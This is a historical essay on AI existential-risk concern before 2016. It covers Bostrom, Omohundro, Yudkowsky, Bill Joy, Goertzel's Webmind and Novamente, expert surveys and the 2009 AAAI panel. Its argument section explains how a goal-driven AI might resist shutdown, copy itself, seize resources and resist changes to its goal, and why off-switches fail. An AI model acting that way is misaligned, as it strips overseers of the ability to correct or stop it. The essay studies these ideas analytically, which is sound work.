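# AI safety concern inside technology companies before 2016

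## Who warned about AI before 2016, and what they feared

Between 2000 and 2015, a small number of researchers, executives and investors came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Philosophers call a danger on that scale an existential risk. AI risk here means the existential risk from advanced AI, not bias, loss of privacy or unemployment. Some of these people worked at technology companies such as Sun Microsystems, Microsoft, Google and Baidu. Others founded or financed companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, that set out to build advanced AI.

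Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist, would be an AI able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in almost every field. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good explained how AGI might lead to superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces what became of the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that it might end in the physical extinction of the human race. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the event to 2045 and looked forward to it. The astronomer Martin Rees put both men at or beyond "the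 visionary fringe", which was fair, since their writing had no formal framework or observations behind it. In the following decade a few people restated the worry as an argument with separate steps, so that a critic could say which step was wrong.

### The argument

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so making a system more capable does nothing to improve its goal. His deliberately silly examples of goals were counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi and maximising the number of paperclips. He thought it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like these than one with human values.

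The thesis is an answer to people who expect a very clever machine to work out for itself what is right. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. Mark Waser had argued the opposite in 2008, that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Others found the premise close to obvious. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and complained that the rest of the wording was jargon. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and gives no probability that engineers would build a machine with a bad goal.

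Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, feared that AI's builders would be overconfident. In a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) of his chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but they might press one whose effect they had misunderstood. He imagined researchers who build AI by combining algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how the whole works, yet believe the result will be friendly. He thought not knowing how to build a friendly AI was survivable as long as the builders recognized their ignorance.

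The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless-looking goal can still be dangerous. He made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on AGI, published in the proceedings in February 2008. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis that March and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a chess robot. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself on to other machines and steal resources.

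The robot could resist being switched off without malice or fear of death. Suppose that it values only winning chess games, and that it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Any action that lowers the chance of a switch-off by one percentage point is then worth ten games, and the robot will take that action whenever it would lose fewer than ten games by doing so. By the same reasoning, it would seek money, computing power and energy, since more of each means more or better chess. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a robot that came to prefer draughts would win less chess, which is a loss by its present standard. Omohundro allowed for odd exceptions. In a conflict, for instance, a system might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and letting its opponent see that desire.

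Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea, with credit, and renamed it instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons why the makers could not simply correct their mistake. Omohundro thought that obstacles to self-modification would fail for the same reason that the drives arise. If changing its own code serves the system's goal, a barrier around the code is one more problem to solve, and a built-in aversion to self-modification is a reason to build a second machine without the aversion. Careful wording of the goal helps less than one might hope. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence told to make paperclips converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. If it is told instead to make exactly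 one million and then stop, it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and turns the planet into counting equipment.

Nate Soares and colleagues later examined the off switch itself, and Burden et al. summarise the difficulty. The designer has to assign some value to the outcome in which a human presses the button:

- If the value is lower than that of carrying on, the system will prevent the press.
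- If it is higher, the system will behave in whatever way forces the overseers to press.
- If the two are equal, the system can take wild gambles and force a shutdown whenever a gamble goes badly.

None of these settings produces a system that accepts correction, which researchers call "corrigible". This would matter less with a machine of ordinary ability, because its makers could outwit it, but a superintelligence is by definition better at that than they are.

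Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together and introduced them to a general audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and it became the book most executives and investors had in mind when they discussed the subject.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that an advanced AI will behave like an agent maximising a score. Omohundro defended this assumption with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. He argued that a system able to inspect itself would remove such flaws until it behaved as a rational economic agent. Burden et al. reply that humans are the most generally intelligent creatures known and do not obviously maximise anything, so general intelligence does not require it. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would be a maximiser.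 Even people who took the subject seriously disagreed about how fast AI would advance. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online how AIs might improve their own capabilities, and Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of all the others.

### The groups that spread it

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features for a benevolent machine, and "Friendly AI" became the usual term in the 2000s for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. At some point the institute stopped trying to hasten AI and turned to its dangers. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,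 says the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, giving the subject a university affiliation that the Singularity Institute could not provide. The difference mattered to outsiders. A profile in Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, emphasized that Yudkowsky never attended college and described his prose as having the arrogance of an autodidact but also a good deal of charm. The third meeting place was LessWrong, a community blog on rationality that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that after years of failing to interest people in AI risk, he had gone back to explaining the basics of clear thinking, and that the Singularity Institute had grown faster since. The Future of Life Institute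 (FLI) followed in 2014 and became known through a conference it held in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

The circles of people warning about AI were tiny. In 2006 Yudkowsky could find no major work on AI as a global catastrophic risk to cite. In December 2012 FHI hosted a conference on AGI in Oxford and a companion conference on its impacts and risks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a combined attendance of 111. Many of the same names recur across the documents. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thanks Bostrom, Hanson and Ben Goertzel, who was himself trying to build AGI, for their comments.

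At the Singularity Institute's conferences, the Singularity Summits, researchers and futurists spoke to audiences that included technology entrepreneurs, so people with alarming theories about AI could meet potential funders. An attendee who became convinced that AGI was possible and would change everything might conclude that it was dangerous, a good investment, or both.

### Why companies began to matter

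For most of the 2000s, the warnings had no obvious recipient, because no large company was visibly close to building the kind of AI they described. That changed in 2012. Neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain, were decades old, but faster hardware now let engineers build much larger, "deep" networks with many layers. Burden et al. describe the results that followed, first in image recognition and then in Atari games, which a single type of network learned to play about as well as people. The computation used by leading systems had doubled roughly every two years from 1960 until around 2012, when it began to double every few months.

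Computation on that scale was expensive, and large internet companies had the money, the data centres and the data. They also wanted the few people who knew how to train the networks. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton and Facebook hired Yann LeCun in 2013, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. After these hires, people who feared AGI knew which companies to approach.

Deep learning also seemed to fit Yudkowsky's complaint, in a 2006 draft, about builders who do not understand what they have built. Engineers found methods that worked but could not say in detail how a trained network reached its answers. Yudkowsky can hardly claim to have foreseen the success of neural networks, since he was scornful of them in the same draft and compared the hopes of their early enthusiasts to alchemy.

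### What other AI researchers thought

There were two attempts in these years to find out whether this was a minority view among people who knew the field, but both have serious defects.

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing experts in 2011 to ask about risks from AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), which collects the interviews, dates the series to 2011–2013, and the list on LessWrong has 36 names. Most were academics in AI or computer science, such as Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of the field. Others worked in other fields, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. Kruel asked when AI would match humans, how fast it might then improve itself, how important it was to study the risks beforehand, and how likely human extinction was if somebody built a self-modifying AI without proof that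 it was safe.

In the early rounds, those who estimated the probability of extinction gave low figures. Pat Hayes said zero and called the whole idea "ludicrous". Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said 0.1%, and Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories said less than 1%. Nilsson said 0.01% for the current century, but he also gave a 90% chance that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within five years, and he thought awareness of the risks was too low. David Plaisted was surprised that people were not more concerned, but he was not worried himself because he found the problems of AI so hard. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was far more alarmed than any of them.

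Hayes gave the fullest reasons. He said a manufactured system would have no emotional attitude to people, and no lust for power unless someone built it in. Omohundro's argument never relied on emotion, so the first point misses it. The second is stronger, because a machine that only answers questions has no ambitions, which makes the chess robot a poor model for it. Although Kruel had donated to the Singularity Institute, he had a similar doubt. He thought Omohundro's paper was close to circular, since starting from an agent that pushes every goal to its logical extreme already assumes the problem.

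The series is a poor measure of opinion because Kruel chose whom to write to and the recipients chose whether to reply. In the first round, eleven experts either declined or did not want their answers published. One regarded the subject as a waste of time, and another said he was more forthcoming in bars. A third said that a company had bought his firm and that its policies prohibited him from taking part, a small early sign of how the hiring race would limit public discussion. Kruel also changed the questions as he went, dropping the phrase "human-level" after several people objected to it, so early and late answers are not directly comparable. On the discussion page of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, he defended the wording as neutral and said he had twice asked the community to improve it, but this does not address the selection problem.

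In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a more systematic survey. They sent one questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in the Oxford AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents were to suppose that such a machine existed and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, the last of which was described as "existential catastrophe".

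| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent across all groups gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, a 90% chance by 2075, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom reported about a one in three chance of a bad outcome, which combines the responses for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

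That headline result depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised. The most cited authors put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire, and people who share his views may well not have replied either. Müller and Bostrom tested for this by pressing 28 non-respondents to reply. Three did, and their predicted dates were on the whole no later than the others', but three people are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions and had no well-founded forecast to offer. (AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the first group's response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of replies.) A larger sample alone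 would not have solved the problem either. AI Impacts' 2023 survey obtained 2,778 responses, but its response rate was 15%.

Even so, 8% is a remarkable figure for an existential catastrophe, coming from 29 of the most cited people in the field. It is much higher than the near-zero answers that Kruel received, and part of the gap must come from the form of the questions, since offering people five outcomes encourages them to give each one some probability. The worry was not new, either. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. The expected date had shifted more. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate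 every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would take more than 50 years. An executive could easily find expert support for either ignoring the warnings or taking them seriously.

### The evidence for what happened inside companies

Surveys record opinions, but they don't show what a particular person told an employer or an investor, or what resulted. That information has to come from other material, most of which is obviously slanted.

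Posts, papers and emails from the time are the best evidence for dates and wording, because they were written before anyone knew how things would turn out. Yudkowsky, for example, has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, and only the old documents show what he believed then. But these sources overrepresent people who liked to write about AI risk, such as those who posted on LessWrong, while executives who dismissed a warning in conversation seldom left a written record. Private emails have often become public because of a lawsuit, in which case each side's lawyers chose the ones that helped their client.

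Memoirs and later interviews cover conversations that nobody wrote down, but they are subject to hindsight. Once AI risk had become a respectable subject, founders had good reason to remember worrying about it early, and former sceptics to remember being more open-minded than they were. Books by journalists with authorised access contain more detail from more people, whose accounts can be checked against each other. But the company still controls that access, and staff who left on bad terms are harder to reach and sometimes bound by agreements not to talk.

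Court testimony is also a later recollection, but witnesses give it under oath, can be cross-examined, and face penalties for lying. However, they answer only the questions lawyers ask, often a decade after the event, and in a dispute over control of an AI company, some of them stand to gain or lose billions of dollars.

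## Early warnings at Sun Microsystems, Webmind and Novamente

In April 2000 Wired published a long warning by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Readers could not easily dismiss Joy as someone who disliked computers, because he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design Sun's microprocessors, worked on the Java programming language and co-chaired a committee that advised the American president on information technology.

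### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle arguing in a hotel bar about whether people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most described a future in which people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. He began showing the passage to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who wrote it.

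The roboticist Hans Moravec described another route to extinction. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive their prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. In Kaczynski's scenario, people give up control for convenience. Neither scenario requires a machine with a badly chosen goal, which later became the centre of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument.

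Joy worried most about self-replication, because a bomb goes off only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecule-sized machine that can copy itself may become many. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two further reasons. First, they would not need rare materials or large plants, so a small group, or one person, could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Second, governments had developed the weapons of the 20th century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing these technologies under competitive pressure, and he remarked that there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

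Joy's concern about AI rested on a forecast about hardware. He had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that they could keep improving for another 30 years. By 2030 he expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is what doubling every 18 months would produce. He thought that would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and that a robot species would then be only a small step away. This is the weakest part of the essay, since building a mind also requires knowing how to design one. Joy had spent 20 years trying to make software reliable and admitted that he had not managed it. He concluded that intelligent machines would go wrong, but his experience could equally suggest that nobody would get them to work by 2030. He gave no probability of his own, but quoted the philosopher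 John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction.

Joy considered and rejected escaping into space and building defensive shields. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons had since reinforced. To verify compliance, he wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Trade secrets that inspectors saw would get new legal protection. He also wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered badly for it.

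Biological weapons were a poor precedent, as Joy largely admitted. Armies wanted them, but nobody was selling them to the public, whereas robots and genetic engineering had obvious customers. Joy also never said which AI or robotics research should stop, so a manager who agreed with him would not have known which project to cancel.

### The reply from Xerox, and what happened at Sun

The essay got plenty of attention. Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted the "buzz" and said Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN. Wired's letters page, *Rants & Raves* (2000), described an "overwhelming outpouring" of responses.

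John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto research centre, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher and consultant at the centre, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) said that futurists look at a technology in isolation from the people around it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists had expected an apocalypse. Then environmentalists, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly slowed the development of nuclear technology. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable a year earlier, but Monsanto had since suspended its research on sterile seeds, and the industry was struggling with consumer boycotts.

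Brown and Duguid accused Joy of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Chemists had found a peptide that could copy itself, but Brown and Duguid argued that this was very far from a robot species, and that governments and courts would intervene along the way. They also doubted that robots were a great threat, because robots could not learn in any significant way. Robots' greatest handicap, in their view, was having no social life, which is where people pick up speech and common sense. The claim about learning was fair in 2000, and although deep learning later undermined it, their point about governments and courts does not depend on it.

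Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, had told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but Joy was not reassured. In his essay, he wrote that the last step to uncontrolled replication need not be large or hard, and that it might come as suddenly as the news of the first cloned mammal. He also cited the failure of the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, after which the arms race went ahead.

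The disagreement is about whether societies get a warning they can survive. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl could turn people against nuclear power because nearly everyone survived them. If a society did not survive its first serious accident with a self-replicating machine, its institutions would have no chance to react. But Joy had not shown how the robots of 2000 could lead to such an accident. Brown and Duguid were unfair to compare him with Malthus and H. G. Wells, who sounded an alarm but gave little thought to the response, because Joy had written at some length about inspections. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their argument, accepted that self-replication posed a profound challenge. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) similarly shared the worry about self-replication but rejected relinquishment.

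There is no sign that Sun changed anything in response to Joy's essay, which asked nothing of Sun in particular. The company had no programme to build an intelligent machine. Joy wanted a wider discussion. He had raised the subject twice at Aspen Institute events, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He also wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work on software if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day. That day had not come by October 2000, when *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000), a newspaper article about his warning, still described him as Sun's chief scientist. He later left the company and became a venture capitalist.

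### Webmind

Ben Goertzel was trying to sell an intelligent machine while Joy was worrying about them. Goertzel, a former lecturer in mathematics, psychology and computer science, started Webmind in New York with five co-founders. A week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that its purpose had been to create and commercialise the world's first truly intelligent computer program. His account is valuable because he wrote it before he could know how AI would turn out, but it was visibly influenced by his search for new investors at the time.

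Goertzel thought of a mind as a large population of small programs, or agents, that recognise patterns in one another and create further agents. His team grouped the agents into modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and feelings and goals. The system was then supposed to develop like a child, first learning what moving a file was like in a simple world of files and data, and later understanding "moving to a new house" by analogy.

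The system never got that far. Version 0.5, which the team finished at the start of 2001, had hundreds of interacting settings to tune and ran hundreds of times too slowly to be taught. Goertzel called it three-quarters complete, but there is little reason to trust that estimate, since by his own account the team had already thought it was almost there in 1999. Webmind had scheduled completion, with "true human-level intelligence", for mid-2002.

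Funding arrived irregularly. The family of one co-founder, Lisa Pazer, paid for the first few months. A Wall Street Journal column then brought in cheques from wealthy readers, a friend lent a substantial sum, and a small Chicago venture-capital firm invested. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before payday. Finally Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, invested his own money, raised more from his associates and became chief executive. Goertzel believed that only a few of the early investors understood the project. A partner in the Chicago firm pitched it to others as the "best cocktail party investment", telling them they would be incredibly rich if it worked and could say they had been in on an interesting swindle if it failed.

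At its largest, Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. To cover the cost, it sold simpler products made from pieces of the AI system. One predicted financial markets from the news, but buyers did not believe it worked because they had met too many frauds making the same claim. Another sorted documents into categories and had a few customers, including dot-com companies that stopped buying when the Internet bubble burst. In the summer of 2000, an overseas media company agreed to invest, then withdrew after eight months of negotiation. A replacement deal collapsed when a minor scandal about one of the investors appeared in the news, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

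Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the impossibility of running creative research like a business. He wished he had raised enough money for five years at the start, as computer chip designers sometimes do. Even that might not have been enough, but a company will obviously struggle if it has to cover its payroll every month with income from an unfinished thinking machine.

Goertzel's account does not discuss danger. He wrote that if no investor appeared, the team might finish the system in its spare time and release it on the Internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the music-sharing service. A reader on LessWrong later joked that Goertzel must have caused the stock-market crash, because if the money had lasted, he would have finished the machine and nobody would be alive to discuss it.

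### Novamente and the name "AGI"

In April 2001, Goertzel (2001) reported that several dozen developers were working unpaid while he looked for someone to finance a successor to Webmind. That June, in *Cognitive Bioscience*, he invited members of SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman AI, to invest in a firm that would apply Webmind's technology to data on genes and proteins (Goertzel, 2001). He continued his work on general AI at another company, Novamente, which had the same ambition as Webmind but a much smaller payroll.

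Shane Legg worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind, so he had seen an AGI company run out of money before he began his doctorate and years before he co-founded another, DeepMind.

Legg also proposed the field's name. At Webmind, Goertzel had used "real AI" in *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001) for programs with general intelligence, as opposed to programs for narrow problems. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin, who had managed the Brazilian team, were editing a book on the subject with the provisional title "Real AI", which was bound to annoy researchers working on narrow problems. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he emailed friends for suggestions and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", had the drawback that Searle already used it for a claim about whether machines really have minds. In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel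 on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel complained that Legg's phrase lacked "pizazz", but he had found nothing better.

Neither man knew that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" already existed. Mark Gubrud had used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on military dangers, where he wrote that such AI and advanced nanotechnology would change war far more than the Pentagon expected. This is the earliest known use of the term, but Goertzel, who wanted to build such a system, popularized it.

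### An AGI builder at the Singularity Institute

In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on code from Novamente. Goertzel took the title of director of research at the Institute while still running his company. The appointment seems bizarre, because people at the Institute believed that a careless AGI project could kill everyone. The LessWrong reader who joked about the stock market was also puzzled by the appointment.

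Webmind's method was also similar to the one Yudkowsky had attacked in his 2006 draft. Goertzel later said that, despite his title at the Institute, he had directed no research there except OpenCog. His connection to the Institute weakened when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as its head. The Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

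He set out this history in October 2010, in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. He wrote it because people influenced by the Singularity Institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One of them compared going ahead without being 100% sure of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel agreed that AGI might, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety is highly likely to do so. He said that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises and answered each:

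- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. He found this reasonably plausible, but thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly drift into having no respect for them. He replied that human values already take many forms and have kept changing, and that they seemed fairly robust to him.
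- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it rapidly improves itself far beyond human control. He thought this possible, but very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.
- A hard takeoff from a design without proven safety would probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist. He had no strong view of the odds, which he thought would depend on features that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

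He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and a proof about a physical machine would rest on physics that scientists might later revise. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any practical AGI would be partly unpredictable.

His alternative was to build weak systems first, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He was more afraid of malicious people using early AGI than of a hard takeoff. Delay could also mean more deaths, because advanced AI might cure diseases that were killing people every day.

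Goertzel's plan depends on his answer about hard takeoff. Researchers can learn from their mistakes if early systems stay weak for years, but not if one of them abruptly improves itself. In the first case, experiment is clearly a better guide than theory alone. Goertzel was right that showing a disaster to be possible does not make it likely, but he also said he could not estimate the odds of a takeoff with any confidence, which is a poor basis for going ahead. His reply about values is weaker. Human values have changed a great deal while remaining human, but we can infer little from that about a machine that copied them slightly wrong. His reconstruction also left out Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, although Omohundro had made it at the first conference in Goertzel's own AGI series.

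Readers criticized the essay in detail in a LessWrong thread, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. Goertzel had named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. One commenter asked for evidence about Bostrom, and the discussion centered on whether he believed the idea or only urged caution, as Goertzel also did. Another thought the Institute had begun with a scarier idea, which was to build a friendly AI first because it could not trust anyone else to do so. A third did not understand how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, yet be surprised that his project alarmed them.

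The two sides kept talking. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) with a list of points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course.

Goertzel also mentions Joy in his essay, saying that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress, whatever Joy wrote. Joy had reached a national audience and drawn a reply from Xerox's chief scientist, but he had no AI project to slow down and no specific request for anyone who did. Goertzel had a project, so his critics could tell him to stop, and he refused. His refusal made little practical difference while he had so little money, but it would have been more serious coming from a well-financed company with the same plan.

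In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015), still chairman of Novamente, argued with Bostrom's book of the same name. By Goertzel's summary, Bostrom wanted advanced AI to be heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. Such a restriction might well have shut out a firm like Novamente.

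## Eric Horvitz at Microsoft

Bill Joy had wanted the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to discuss the dangers of new technology. Eight years later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held such a discussion at the request of Eric Horvitz, its president from 2007 to 2009. Horvitz had a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford and worked at Microsoft Research, where by 2015 he ran the main laboratory, in Redmond. As AAAI president he had the standing, which Joy and Yudkowsky lacked, to ask leading AI researchers to spend months on a question that many of them associated with science fiction.

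### The panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Horvitz commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI published terms of reference under which the panel would consider whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to concerns that people could lose control of them, and ask whether researchers needed guidelines. The terms mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity alongside popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Horvitz said in July 2009 that the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, because people who feared the rise of intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

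The panel's 25 members included Andrew Ng, whom Baidu hired five years later; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; and Sebastian Thrun, who led the development of Google's self-driving car. Omohundro was not a member, nor was anyone from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

After several months of email and telephone calls, 19 panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, and that the two meetings were only partly comparable. The biologists had recently learned to modify genes and met during a moratorium on their research. The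 chairs saw no such emergency in AI, where progress had been fairly smooth and scientists themselves openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August 2009. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on AI risk, which began with the fears of lay people, novelists and futurists. Its members reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and on rules for autonomous machines. The panel generally doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Even so, members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, to help estimate how likely and dangerous each was. The group suggested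 telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

It is odd to reassure people that an intelligence explosion is unlikely while asking for research on what the term means and how likely it is. Perhaps different members wanted different things. Horvitz and Selman gave no argument or probability to support the scepticism, and they did not say how many members agreed. Kurzweil is the only futurist they named, and they did not discuss Omohundro's chess robot, which can resist its owner without an intelligence explosion.

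The other two subgroups worked on nearer-term problems. Milind Tambe's subgroup considered how AI might protect privacy, how people and machines could hand control back and forth, and how criminals or hostile governments might use malware that learned about its victims and acted in secret. David Waltz's subgroup looked at who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly, unforeseen damage, and at machines that display feelings they do not have.

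Horvitz, Selman and six other members had already presented the highlights on 15 July, in an hour-long session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). The press coverage on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page includes a New York Times article whose headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", was nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded.

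### Whether the panel had analysed the risk

The Singularity Institute's side did not believe the panel had examined the problem properly. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky about this on LessWrong, in a question thread that opened on 11 November 2009 (*Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Yudkowsky replied that he could see no arguments in the report. From experience, he assumed the members had exchanged snap judgements and moved on, without breaking the problem into parts to examine separately. The philosopher David Chalmers, another outsider, had broken it down in this way at a Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky said someone who did so would have earned a serious reply even if he had reached different conclusions. He admitted he might be wrong about the panel, because he knew Horvitz was capable.

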